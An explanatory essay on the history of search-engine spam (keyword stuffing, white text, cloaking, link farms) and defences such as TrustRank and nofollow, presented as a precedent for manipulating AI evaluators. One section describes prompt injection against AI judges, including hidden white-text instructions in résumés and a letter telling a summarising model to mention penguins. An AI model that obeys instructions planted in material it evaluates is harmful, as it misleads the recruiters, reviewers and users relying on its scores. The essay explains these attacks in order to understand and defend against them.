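# Search-engine spam and cloaking as a precedent for the manipulation of AI evaluators

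## Why people write for the machine that judges them

Search spam is anything people do to make a web page rank higher in a search engine than its value to users justifies. It began in the mid-1990s, soon after web search itself, when search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them and some site owners began adding words for the search engine alone. Search companies responded with detection software, published rules, penalties and new ranking methods, and the contest has continued since.

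Organisations now use large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to recommend products, screen job applicants and help review scientific papers. Some of the people being judged have started writing for the model, and a few of their methods, such as putting white text on a white page, come from search spam.

### How a search engine ranks pages

Google's guide for site owners divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving results. Nobody keeps a central list of web pages, so a program called a crawler has to discover them, mostly by following links on pages it has already visited. It downloads the text, images and video from the pages it finds. Software then analyses each page, groups it with any near-identical copies, and stores the results in an enormous database called the index. When a user types a query, the engine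 looks for matching pages in the index and ranks them. Hundreds of factors can affect the ranking. The whole process is automatic, and Google takes no payment for a higher ranking.

*Web Spam Taxonomy*, a 2005 paper by the Stanford computer scientists Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, describes search ranking as a combination of two scores, relevance and importance. Relevance measures how well a page's text matches the query. In the paper's example, 6 of a page's 30 words are "apple", and 4 of the 40 pages in the collection mention apples. The word's share of the page is 6/30, or 0.2, and its rarity in the collection is 40/4, or 10. The page's relevance score for the query "apple" is the product of these numbers, 2. For a longer query, the engine adds up the products for each matching word.

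If the owner then types "apple" six more times, the word makes up 12 of 36 words and the score rises to about 3.3, but the page holds no more information about apples than before. This is keyword stuffing, one of the oldest forms of search spam.

A page's importance is its general popularity, regardless of the query. Search engines have often inferred it from links, since a page that more pages link to is probably more important. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* still describes PageRank, the company's best-known link-based measure, as fundamental, though only one signal among many.

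### What search and AI judging have in common

Computer scientists were working on document search decades before the web existed, but on collections such as those of libraries, where somebody had already vetted the contents. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011) contrasts these collections with the "open Web", where anyone can publish anything and a search engine cannot take quality for granted. A relevance score that works well in a library can fail badly on the open web, because the people writing the pages know that a score exists.

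The trouble arises when people or organisations write the text that an evaluator uses to judge their pages, papers, résumés or products, when they gain from a high score, and when they can change the text more easily than the quality it should reflect. The last condition matters most. Typing "apple" six more times takes a few seconds, and if it took as much effort as learning something new about apples, nobody would bother with spam. A job applicant can likewise add a skill to a résumé in less time than it takes to acquire one, and a scientist can rewrite an abstract more easily than rerun an experiment.

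People spam search engines mostly for money. Users look at and click on only the top few results, so a page's position largely determines how many visitors it gets. Castillo and Davison cite estimates from 2005 of what a typical spammer expected to earn: a few dollars per sale through Amazon or eBay, about 6 dollars per sale of Viagra, and 20 to 40 dollars for each new member of a pornographic site. Few visitors buy anything, so a spammer needed millions of page views to stay in profit. This gave spammers a reason to automate, and they generated millions of pages.

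Advertisers on a results page pay for every click, so they lose money when they attract people who want something else. Castillo and Davison therefore describe paid search as fairly self-regulated. Clicks on unpaid results are free to the page's owner, so a misleading page can draw a million uninterested visitors at almost no cost and still sell something to a handful of them.

Spammers do not know the ranking formula, so their best strategy, according to Castillo and Davison, is to try to game any signal they believe the engine uses. A signal that helps an engine find good pages therefore becomes a target as soon as spammers suspect the engine uses it.

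### What counts as spam

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spamming as any deliberate human action meant to give a page "an unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance", considering the page's true value. When they searched a major engine for "Kaiser pharmacy", the second result came from a site that repeated a few lines of dictionary definitions over thousands of pages, which linked to dozens of others. The site was useless to someone looking for a pharmacy and apparently existed to raise the ranking of other pages.

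The definition compares a page's score with its true value, which no search engine can measure directly. In practice, engines and researchers look for the techniques that spammers use. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina divide these into boosting and hiding, a distinction that carries over well to AI judges. Boosting techniques raise a page's score, for instance by repeating keywords or adding links from pages that the spammer controls. Hiding techniques don't affect the score but keep visitors and the search company's staff from noticing the boosting. A spammer can print the repeated keywords in the same colour as the background, so that the crawler picks them up but a human reader sees blank space. Another hiding technique is cloaking, in which the site serves one version of a page to the crawler and another to everyone else.

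Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10 to 15% of the content on the web was spam. They based this on three counts from 2002 and 2003, all of which relied on people inspecting a sample by hand. In two of the counts, spam made up 6.9% and 8.1% of pages. In the third, which counted whole sites, it made up 18%. The samples differed in date and method, which could explain part of the spread. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also suggest that the people doing the counting may not have agreed on what spam was.

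### The dispute over legitimate optimization

People had good reason to disagree about what counts as spam, because a whole industry works close to the line. Search engine optimization, or SEO, is the business of making pages rank higher in unpaid search results. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spamming strictly, as any action intended to raise a page's ranking without improving its true value, and they conclude that most optimizers engage in it. Some optimizers preferred a narrower definition, under which a page is spam only if it ranks for queries unrelated to its topic. A shoe shop that arranges a few hundred links to its own site to rank for "shoes" is spamming under the strict definition but not the narrow one.

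The objection to the strict view is that some optimization helps readers. Google's starter guide advises site owners to give each page a clear and accurate title, to describe images in words, and to think about what readers will type. It notes that some people search for "charcuterie" and others for "cheese board". Suppose the owner of a page on charcuterie adds "cheese board" for the second group. The page contains no new information about cured meat, but it is now worth more to readers who know only the plainer phrase, because they can find it. Whether the change is spam therefore depends on whether "true value" includes being easy to find. It probably should, at least where the added words are accurate. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina themselves grant that some optimizers benefit the whole web by helping authors create well-structured, high-quality pages.

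An older test is meant to avoid the question of value. Castillo and Davison report that Alan Perkins proposed in 2001 to define spam as any attempt to deceive a search engine's relevancy algorithm. He exempted anything people would still do if search engines did not exist, and anything a search engine has given written permission for. The second exemption is needed for practices such as submitting a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for the crawler. Hardly anyone would make one without search engines, but Google invites site owners to do so. Because permission counts, however, the search company decides where optimization ends and can move the line whenever it likes. Castillo and Davison call the boundaries fuzzy, since every engine seems to allow some optimization.

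Google distinguishes acceptable optimization from spam by its purpose. Google (2022) called SEO a helpful activity when site owners apply it to "people-first content", meaning pages that they write for human readers and not primarily for ranking. Google's current spam policies likewise forbid white text on a white background when the aim is solely to manipulate search engines, but allow text that only screen readers can access, because it helps blind users. Both kinds of text are invisible on the page and readable by a machine. They differ in why somebody put them there, which a crawler cannot observe.

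### AI judges and prompt injection

An AI judge is a language model that somebody uses to score, rank, review or recommend documents, people or products. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

Here $X_n$ is the set of $n$ items under evaluation, and $C$ is the context, including the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples. $P_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$. The result $R$ can be a score, a ranking or a choice of the best items. The model assesses a single item on its own, compares two items, and ranks three or more. In the cases relevant here, the evaluator writes $C$ and the evaluated party writes $X_n$.

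The arrangement has spread to several settings where people have a lot to gain from a good result. In AI search, an engine retrieves candidate pages, a second program narrows them to a small set, and a language model writes an answer that cites only a few, so companies compete to be cited (Li, Shao and colleagues, *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, 2026). In résumé screening, a model scores or ranks applicants for a recruiter, a task that *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) treats as a case of AI judging. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that about 1% of résumés carried hidden instructions to the model. In paper review, a model helps to assess a manuscript that its authors are eager to publish.

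All of these systems are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats part of the material it was given to process as an instruction. A word-counting formula does not have this weakness. Suppose a town library uses a language model to summarise each letter from its readers in two sentences. One reader, writing about opening hours, includes a line asking whoever summarises the letter to mention penguins. The model returns an accurate sentence about opening hours and a remark about penguins, because it followed a line that the librarian meant only as material to summarise.

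Prompt injection can happen because the model receives the librarian's instruction and the reader's letter as one continuous text, the prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can lower the risk by labelling the letter as data or training the model to give priority to the librarian, but David C expects that they may never remove it. In the formula above, the extra "apples" changed $X$ but not the criteria, $C$, whereas a successful injection puts text in $X$ that the model treats as criteria.

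A hidden prompt in white text, say in a résumé, combines the two kinds of technique that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina separated. The instruction is the boosting technique, since its purpose is to raise the score. The white colour is the hiding technique, which keeps a recruiter who opens the file from seeing the instruction. The colour has no effect on the score, because software that extracts text from a document typically passes on the words without it.

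Search companies already address search spam and the manipulation of AI in the same policies. Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers as spam, and Microsoft's revised guidelines for its search engine Bing have full sections on both keyword stuffing and prompt injection, as Search Engine Journal reported.

The dispute over optimization has also carried over from search engines to AI. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing content so that AI-written answers cite or recommend it more often, and it doesn't require injected instructions or hidden text. An author can add statistics, citations and a more authoritative tone to a page without changing its factual content. Li and colleagues write that optimization and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism". A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with a page changed this way, and a filter that demoted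 pages for containing statistics and citations would demote many of the best ones.

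## Keyword stuffing and hidden text, 1994 to 2006

In 1994 the World Wide Web Worm, one of the first web search engines, had an index of 110,000 pages and answered about 1,500 queries a day. By November 1997 the search engine AltaVista claimed to handle roughly 20 million a day. These figures come from *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper in which Brin and Page introduced Google as a Stanford prototype. The paper also reports that the share of web servers with .com addresses rose from 1.5% in 1993 to more than 60% in 1997. By then, people with something to sell could reach a large audience through search engines.

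### Scoring a page by its words

WebCrawler, AltaVista and Lycos relied mainly on the content of pages and on keywords in their addresses, according to Castillo and Davison. Engines of this kind used variations on a formula called TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina write the score of a page $p$ for a query $q$ as

$$\text{TFIDF}(p,q) = \sum_{t \in p,\; t \in q} \text{TF}(t) \cdot \text{IDF}(t)$$

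$\text{TF}(t)$ is the term's share of the words on the page, $\text{IDF}(t)$ is its rarity in the collection, and the sum covers every term shared by the page and the query. In the earlier example, "apple" made up 6 of the page's 30 words, so the page scored 0.2 × 10 = 2.

If the owner adds "apple" 20 more times in text that visitors cannot see, the word makes up 26 of 50 words, its share rises to 0.52, and the page scores 5.2. The usual version of the formula, which Castillo and Davison give, takes the logarithm of the rarity figure, so that a word found on every page adds nothing to the score. Both scores are lower under this version, but the stuffed page still scores 2.6 times as high as the original.

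A page's owner controls TF completely but has little influence over IDF, which depends on what everyone else has written. Each added repetition raises the score by less than the one before. With 200 hidden repetitions the page would score about 9, and it could never score above 10, because a word's share of the page cannot exceed 100%.

The formula could rank pages badly even without spam. Brin and Page saw a major engine return, for the query "Bill Clinton", a page containing only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". The page scored very well because two of its three words matched the query. They also report that in November 1997 only one of the four leading commercial engines listed itself in the top ten results for its own name.

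Google's prototype limited how much a page could gain by repeating a word. It counted how often the word occurred in each kind of place, such as the title or the body text, and converted each count into a weight. The weight rose in proportion to the count at first and then levelled off, so repetitions beyond a certain number added nothing. The prototype combined the word score with PageRank, which was calculated from links.

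### Repetition, dumping, weaving and stitching

Repeating a few words makes a page highly relevant to a few queries. To match many queries, spammers added large numbers of unrelated words to a page, sometimes an entire dictionary, a technique Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call dumping. Dumping works for obscure terms, because there may be only a couple of relevant pages and even a poor match can reach the top results. It doesn't help with a query like "hotels", where thousands of better pages compete. A limit on repetition does not stop dumping, because each added word needs to appear only once.

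Other spammers reused text written by someone else. In weaving, they copied a text such as a news article and inserted their search terms at random positions. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give the example of a maxim about tact interrupted by "airfare", "plane tickets" and "hotel rooms". The copied words dilute the repeated terms, so a filter that looks for simple repetition may miss them. In phrase stitching, spammers joined sentences from different sources so that the page could appear in results for any of the original topics. Each sentence reads normally by itself, and a program can produce millions of such pages.

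Engines also gave different weights to different parts of a page. Words in the title usually counted for more than words in the body, so spammers filled titles with keywords. Some engines split web addresses into words, so spammers used long addresses that combined, for example, a camera's make and model with "buy", "lens" and "case". Engines also treated anchor text, the clickable words of a link, as describing the page it pointed to, so spammers could add terms to a page by putting them in links on other pages.

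### White text and the keywords meta tag

Spammers often hid the extra words by making them the same colour as the background. The colour instruction can be in a separate style file, where a program that examines only the page would not find it. Spammers also used scripts to make text invisible and hid links behind transparent images one pixel wide.

Google's prototype index used two bytes for each ordinary word to store its capitalisation, relative font size and position. It did not record colour, so the word score could not distinguish white text from black.

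The keywords meta tag is a line in a page's header where the author can list the page's topics for search engines. Browsers don't display it, so spammers could use it to add invisible text without any tricks. An honest author might list "cameras" and "lenses", but nothing prevented anyone from listing the most popular search terms. Brin and Page wrote that efforts to use such metadata had "largely failed" in web search because people abused any text that users did not see directly. Their prototype still indexed words in meta tags, along with those in titles and links.

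Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that by 2005 search engines gave meta tags low priority or ignored them completely because of heavy spamming. Google (2009) said that it did not use the keywords tag in web ranking and had ignored it for years, so site owners need not worry if a competitor copied their keywords or added their company's name to his own tag. Yahoo announced in 2009 that it had stopped supporting the tag some months before, and Microsoft's Bing declared it dead for search optimization in 2014, as Search Engine Journal recounts.

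Google discounted the meta keywords tag, which means it ignored the manipulated signal without otherwise penalising sites that stuffed it. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Use The Meta Keywords Tag For Rankings?*, adding, removing or spamming the tag makes no difference to a page's position. Google therefore didn't have to decide which keyword lists were dishonest, but it also lost whatever information the honest ones contained. It still uses the meta description tag for the short summaries on its results page. Users read those summaries, so they can compare them with the pages they describe.

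Search engines had thus largely stopped relying on a field that only machines read. White text was harder to deal with because it sat in the body of the page, among the words visitors came to read, and engines could not ignore the body.

### How many pages were spam

*Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2004) supplied the two page-level counts that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina used to estimate how much of the web was spam. For one count, Fetterly's team inspected 751 pages by hand, sampled from 150 million addresses that a crawler visited every week between November 2002 and February 2003. They judged 61 of the pages to be spam, or 8.1%, with a margin of error of 1.95 percentage points.

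The other sample came from a crawl of 429 million pages in the summer of 2002. The researchers chose 1,000 addresses at random but could download only 535 of the pages, of which 37, or 6.9%, were spam. Chance could explain the gap between the two percentages. The 465 missing pages are a more serious problem, because spam pages plausibly disappear from the web faster than others, in which case the true share was higher.

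Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues found a higher figure in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006). They labelled 17,168 English-language pages that Microsoft's MSN Search had collected in August 2004, and found that 2,364, or 13.8%, were spam. The share for the web as a whole was probably higher, since the MSN crawler already discarded some spam. The higher figure doesn't show that spam had doubled in two years, because the earlier samples came from different crawls and were not limited to English. About 70% of the sampled pages in the .biz domain were spam, compared with about 35% in .us and none in .edu.

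### Spam as a statistical outlier

Fetterly and his colleagues at Microsoft were measuring how often web pages change when they noticed that pages in Germany were about nine times as likely to change completely from one week to the next as pages on the web at large. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) attributes this to a single operator, who owned over a million of the roughly 6 million addresses they had crawled in the .de domain. The addresses were spread over 116,654 host names (the part of a web address that names the site), all of which led to one numerical internet address.

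A program there answered each crawler request with a new page, regardless of which page the crawler had requested. It built the pages from grammatical German sentences, so their summaries looked normal in search results. The thousands of host names made the links between the pages look like recommendations from independent sites.

Spam generated by a program tends to differ from the rest of the web in ways that another program can measure. Fetterly and colleagues (2004) examined links, content and the rate at which pages changed, and found that pages with extreme values were very likely to be spam. *Content evaluation*, a patent application by the same three researchers (Manasse, Fetterly and Najork, 2006), lists signs of such spam. Pages generated from one template have almost the same number of words, whereas pages that people write vary in length. Automatically generated host names are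 often unusually long and full of dots, dashes and digits. Thousands or even millions of host names at one IP address are also suspicious, but the researchers warn that some such sites are legitimate, such as online communities and services that host personal pages.

None of these measurements requires a program to understand a page, so they took little enough computation to use on a very large collection. They are also easy to evade. The German operator would have gone undetected if his program had returned the same text whenever a crawler asked for the same address, and Fetterly and colleagues acknowledge that most of their statistical techniques would not have flagged his site.

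They therefore developed a way to detect the stitching. They set aside near-identical copies of pages, then used 84 mathematical functions to select 84 sequences of five consecutive words from each remaining page. The functions were the same for every page, so pages that shared text tended to yield some of the same sequences. The researchers called a sequence popular if it appeared in the samples of at least five pages. On the great majority of the German spam pages, 50 to 80 of the 84 sequences were popular.

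Replicated text alone could not identify spam, because much of the ordinary web was unoriginal too. In two collections totalling 247 million pages, about a third of the pages contained more replicated text than original text, even after the researchers removed near-identical copies. Many of the most popular phrases came from menus, copyright notices and alphabetical lists of American states. When the researchers ranked sites with a lot of replicated text by their number of pages, the German spammer came first and a weather site came second, because weather reports use a small stock of phrases. The method found most stitched pages, but a person still had to check the results to separate spam from legitimate pages such as weather reports.

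### Combining weak signals

Ntoulas and colleagues tried to build a detector that would need less human inspection, using the 17,168 pages they had labelled by hand. They measured dozens of features, most of them simple properties of the text. These are some of the results:

| Feature | Typical page | Where spam was common |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the title | About 5 | Most pages with 24 or more |
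| Average word length | 5 characters | Half of pages averaging 8, and all sampled pages averaging 10 |
| Compression ratio | About 2.1 | 70% of pages at 4.0 or above |
| Visible text as a share of the file | About 10% | More common as the share rose |

The compression ratio is a page's original size divided by its compressed size. Compression software replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to the earlier copy, so repetitive pages shrink more. Word length was useful because some spammers ran words together, as in "freepictures", to reach people who forgot to type the space.

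Ntoulas and colleagues found that spam was more common among pages where visible text made up a high share of the file. They had measured this share because spammers hide keywords in parts of the file that browsers don't display, which should have lowered it. Many spammers apparently didn't bother with layout because they didn't expect people to read the pages, so the files contained little code apart from the text.

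Another group of features measured how ordinary a page's word sequences were. For a page with $k$ overlapping sequences of $n$ words, the researchers computed

$$\text{IndepLH} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\log P(w_{i+1}\cdots w_{i+n})$$

where $P$ is the frequency of a sequence among all the sequences in the collection. A high value means that the page consists of rare sequences. Spam was more common at both extremes, probably because randomly chosen words form sequences that nobody would write, while repetitive spam produces an excess of common ones.

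No feature worked well enough to use alone. The best, compression ratio, caught 660 of the 2,364 spam pages (27.9%) and misclassified 2,068 pages in total. Labeling every page legitimate would have misclassified only slightly more, 2,364.

The researchers then combined the features in a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that software learns from labelled examples. One branch classified a page as legitimate if its five-word sequences were common enough and it contained at most 62 of the 1,000 most common words. To test the method, they divided the labelled pages into ten parts and tested each part with a tree trained on the other nine. The trees caught 82.1% of the spam and made 788 errors. The researchers also trained ten trees in turn, with extra weight on the pages that earlier trees had got wrong, and combined their votes. This caught 86.2% of the spam and made 526 errors.

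Of those 526 errors, 327 were spam pages that the classifier missed and 199 were legitimate pages that it labeled as spam. Those 199 were only 1.3% of the legitimate pages in the sample. At the same rate, the classifier would have flagged about 660,000 legitimate pages in the English part of the 105-million-page collection that the sample came from.

The test also used pages from August 2004, whose authors had no chance to respond to the classifier. A spammer could easily shorten a 24-word title, for example. Ntoulas and colleagues did anticipate that a spammer might repeat a single common word to make a page's vocabulary look more normal, so they also counted how many different common words each page used. Stitched pages like the German ones would have been harder for these features to detect, since most of their word sequences came from sentences that people had written.

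## Link farms and the defence of link-based ranking, 1998 to 2006

Links looked like better evidence of a page's quality than its words did, because a site owner can easily rewrite a page, but most links to it are on other people's sites. Brin and Page compared a link to a citation in an academic paper. They reasoned that a page with even one incoming link was generally worth looking at if the link came from somewhere like Yahoo's home page, since Yahoo was unlikely to link to a poor or broken page.

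Simply counting links would have given little protection against spam, because anyone can make a thousand pages that all link to another page. PageRank instead gives more weight to links from pages that score well, but spammers found that enough worthless pages could still give the page they linked to a high score.

### PageRank

In its normalised form, the PageRank of a page $p$ is

$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{q \to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

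Here $N$ is the number of pages on the web, the sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of links on $q$. A page therefore divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor $d$ lies between 0 and 1, and Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85.

The definition is circular, since each score depends on other scores. A search engine therefore starts by giving every page the same score, then applies the formula to all of them repeatedly until the scores barely change. Brin and Page could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

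They explained the result with an imaginary "random surfer", who starts on a random page and keeps clicking on links without ever going back. At $d$ = 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and otherwise gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. If every page has at least one link, the scores add up to 1 and the average is $1/N$. (Brin and Page printed the formula without dividing $1-d$ by $N$. Scores calculated that way add up to $N$, although their text gives the total as one.)

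Because of the random jumps, every page receives a base share of $(1-d)/N$ even if nobody links to it. Brin and Page mentioned a variant in which only one page, or a chosen group of pages, receives a base share. They wrote that this allowed personalised rankings and "can make it nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". They did not say this about ordinary PageRank, which also gives a base share to every page a spammer creates.

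### The arithmetic of a link farm

A link farm is a set of pages built to raise a target page's ranking by linking to it. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) calculated how much a farm can gain. They did not expect to teach spammers anything, since in their experience all the structures they analysed were already in wide use.

Suppose a spammer owns a target page and $k$ supporting pages. Each supporting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Links from outside the farm add $\lambda$ to the target's score, after damping. If $t$ is the target's score and $s$ is the score of each supporting page, the PageRank formula gives

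$$s = \frac{1-d}{N} + \frac{d\,t}{k}, \qquad t = \lambda + \frac{1-d}{N} + d\,k\,s$$

Substituting the expression for $s$ into the one for $t$ gives

$$t = \lambda + \frac{(1-d)(dk+1)}{N} + d^2 t$$

and therefore

$$t = \frac{1}{1-d^2}\left[\lambda + \frac{(1-d)(dk+1)}{N}\right]$$

At $d$ = 0.85, the target page's score is about $3.6\lambda + (0.46k + 0.54)/N$. With 1,000 supporting pages and no outside links, that is about 460 times the average page's score.

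The farm's 1,001 pages hold a total PageRank of $1001/N$, the same as 1,001 average pages. The links move almost half of this total to the target and leave each supporting page with about $0.54/N$. The target passes 85% of its score to the supporting pages by linking back to them, and they return 85% of what they receive, so about 72% comes back. Without its links to them, the target would score only 128 times the average.

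Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that, with the same pages, a link farm gives its target the highest score when every supporting page links only to the target and the target links back to either one or all of them. A supporting page that also links elsewhere passes less of its score to the target.

The calculation assumes that the spammer has one target and a fixed number of pages, that the crawler finds all of them, and that nothing the farm does changes the value of the outside links. It also assumes that the search engine uses ordinary PageRank and does not notice the farm. The comparison with an average page assumes that every page on the web has links, which was far from true of the data that engines worked with. For *Ranking the Web Frontier*, Eiron, McCurley and Tomlin (2004) had crawled about 1.1 billion pages at IBM but knew of 4.75 billion addresses, so they had no links for most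 of the web they knew about. Engines treated pages without known links in different ways, and the exact multiple depends on the treatment.

Spammers could raise their scores further by cooperating. Suppose two spammers own 1,000 supporting pages each. They link their target pages to each other and delete the targets' links back to the supporting pages. By Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's formula, each target's score rises from 460 to 851 times the average, because the targets now pass their scores to each other and the supporting pages keep only their base shares.

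Larger alliances can leave a member worse off. In one example, ten farms, each with 1,000 to 10,000 supporting pages, link their target pages in a ring. The largest farm's target page would score higher alone, so its owner might reasonably charge the others for staying.

### Links from other people's pages

The farm formula multiplies the score contributed by outside links by 3.6. A single link from a page that has 1,500 times the average score and ten outgoing links raises the target's score as much as 1,000 supporting pages do. Spammers therefore had good reason to look for links on sites they did not own.

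Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's taxonomy of web spam describes several ways spammers got links from other sites. Some added their sites to web directories whose editors did not check submissions carefully. Others set up a "honey pot", a site that offered something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, and contained hidden links to the spammer's target. People who linked to the documentation unknowingly raised the target's score. Spammers also bought expired domain names. Old links to those domains stayed in place for some time, so a spam page could benefit from links that people had honestly given to the previous site.

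According to the taxonomy, building one's own link farm had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier, but by 2005 it was very common because domain registration and web hosting had become much cheaper. The essay *Adversarial Information Retrieval* notes that under plain PageRank every page has a small power of endorsement, and putting another page on a server costs extremely little.

PageRank had not changed in the meantime. Links had been more trustworthy than words because they were harder to fake, and they lost much of that advantage when pages became easy to make. They kept some of it because creating a thousand supporting pages still took more work than typing "apple" a thousand times, and a link from a well-known site was still hard to get.

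### Spam among the highest-ranked sites

Many people had considered PageRank highly resistant to spam because small local changes to links have little effect on scores across the whole web. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) tested this resistance in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*. They grouped all the pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed as of August 2003, several billion in total, into 31 million sites, ranked the sites by PageRank, and divided the list into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The top group contained 86 sites, the second 665, and the bottom 5 million.

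The researchers drew 50 sites from each group, and Gyöngyi inspected all 1,000 by hand, which took weeks. He could not use 252 of them, mostly because they were empty, unreachable or duplicates of better-known sites. Spam sites made up 135 of the remaining 748, or 18%.

This count of whole sites contributed to the estimate that 10 to 15% of web content was spam. It is a poor guide to the whole web because the sample included more than half of the sites in the top group but only one in 100,000 of those in the bottom group. It is more useful as a measure of how high spam sites ranked. Almost 20% of the second-highest group was spam, as was about half of the ninth and tenth groups.

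Each group's sample had at most 50 sites, so the figure for the second group is based on fewer than ten spam sites and could easily be off by several percentage points. Any spam at that level is still striking, because sites in the second group had, on average, about 2,300 times the score of an average site. According to the farm formula, a spammer with no outside links would need up to 5,000 supporting sites to reach that score.

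Similarly, when Eiron and his colleagues ranked 100 million individual pages by PageRank, 11 of the top 20 were pornographic and had got there by manipulation.

### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed a defence called TrustRank, a version of the variant that Brin and Page had mentioned in 1998, in which only a chosen group of pages receives a base share. In TrustRank, a person chooses the group. The method relies on the observation that reputable sites seldom link to spam. Spammers often link to good sites, though, so trust has to pass from a site to the sites it links to.

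The researchers began by looking for sites from which trust would spread widely. They reversed every link in the AltaVista data and ran PageRank on the result. This gave high scores to sites that linked to many others that also had many outgoing links. The top 25,000 sites included a lot of spam, because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large public list of websites, along with its enormous number of links. The researchers discarded every site not listed in a major web directory, which left about 7,900.

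Gyöngyi then inspected the top 1,250 sites by hand and accepted only 178 as seeds. A seed had to be free of spam and have its contents controlled by an identifiable institution, such as a government body, university or company. The researchers hoped such sites would stay reputable for longer.

The computation itself is almost the same as PageRank:

$$TR(p) = (1-d)\,b(p) + d\sum_{q \to p}\frac{TR(q)}{L(q)}$$

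The base share $b(p)$ is 1/178 for each seed and zero for every other site. A site divides its trust among the sites it links to, because people who link to hundreds of sites probably choose each one less carefully. Trust also shrinks by 15% with each link, because a site further from the seeds is less certain to be good. The researchers repeated the calculation 20 times.

A link farm gains very little from this formula. Its supporting pages no longer have base shares to pass on, so the part of the target's score that grew with $k$ is gone:

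$$t = \frac{\lambda}{1-d^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the trust that arrives from outside. Without it the target scores zero, however many supporting pages it has. The multiplier of 3.6 still applies, so a spammer who gets a link from a trusted site can amplify the trust it passes on.

To compare the two rankings, the researchers divided the TrustRank list into groups of the same sizes as the PageRank groups. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average, while reputable sites mostly stayed where they were. The improvement was smaller further down. Of the sample sites in the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. Those ten groups contained only 55% of all the good sites.

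These results warrant caution, partly because Gyöngyi both chose the seeds and judged the sample, although he had first watched search-company experts at work and tried to apply their methods. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them all zero and could not distinguish honest new sites among them from spam. The test also used links from 2003, when no spammer had any reason to target those 178 seeds or their neighbours. If an engine adopted TrustRank, spammers would have much more reason to post links on an unmoderated message board on a university site. Brin and Page's "nearly impossible" therefore seems too strong even for the variant they had in mind, unless the trusted sites can keep spammers' links off their own pages.

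Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also used the difference between the two kinds of score to find farms. They calculated each site's ordinary PageRank, recalculated it with base shares only for known good sites, and measured what fraction of the score disappeared. A farm's target with no outside links loses its whole score. The method picked out 25,000 of the 31 million AltaVista sites, and about 95% of those 25,000 were the targets of very large farms. The result is impressive for the biggest farms, but it doesn't show how many smaller ones the method missed.

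### SpamRank

TrustRank needs a person to inspect the seeds. András Benczúr and three colleagues described a method without this requirement, SpamRank, in the *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (Davison, 2005). They looked at where a page's PageRank comes from. A legitimate page with many supporters usually has a few with high scores and many with low ones, in roughly the same proportions as the web as a whole. The supporters in a farm tend to have similar scores because a program made them all.

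SpamRank first simulates 1,000 random surfers from every page to identify which pages support which. For each page with at least 1,000 supporters, it sorts the supporters by PageRank and tests how closely their distribution follows the expected pattern. If the fit is poor, it penalizes the supporters. It then passes the penalties along links, so that they collect on the pages the suspicious supporters promote.

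Benczúr and colleagues tested SpamRank on 31 million pages from the German .de domain. The pages with the highest SpamRank included a lot of spam, but more than half of a new sample of 100 pages from the top five groups were legitimate. Most of these came from forums, shop catalogues and document archives, where software generates dense internal links that look just like a link farm's. People also found it hard to identify spam. When three of the researchers labelled the same 100 pages, their agreement score was only 0.45, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

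The researchers acknowledged that a spammer could fool SpamRank by building a farm whose supporters had the expected mix of scores. They recommended combining it with many other measurements, including some unrelated to links. *Beyond PageRank* also argues for combining many signals when ranking pages. A spammer who faces PageRank alone has one goal, to get more pages to link to his own. Combining signals makes the ranking harder to manipulate, particularly if the spammer does not know what they are.

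### Comment spam and nofollow

Blogs gave spammers an easier way to get outside links without building a farm, as Mishne, Carmel and Lempel explain in the same proceedings. A spammer could write a simple program that visited random blogs and posted comments with links to his page. Posting was free, and many blogs had high PageRank because they changed often and linked to each other heavily. The comments could say almost anything, since the spammer wrote them for crawlers and did not expect people to click.

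In January 2005 Google, Yahoo, Microsoft's MSN and the blogging company Six Apart announced a joint response, as Hicks (2005) reported in *Search Engines, Bloggers Team to Fight Spam*. Blogging software could now add a label, "nofollow", to the code of any link a visitor posted. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) explained that these links would earn no credit in its rankings but would not count against the site where they appeared. This discounts the links, as with the keywords meta tag, so a labelled comment link adds nothing to $\lambda$ in the farm formula.

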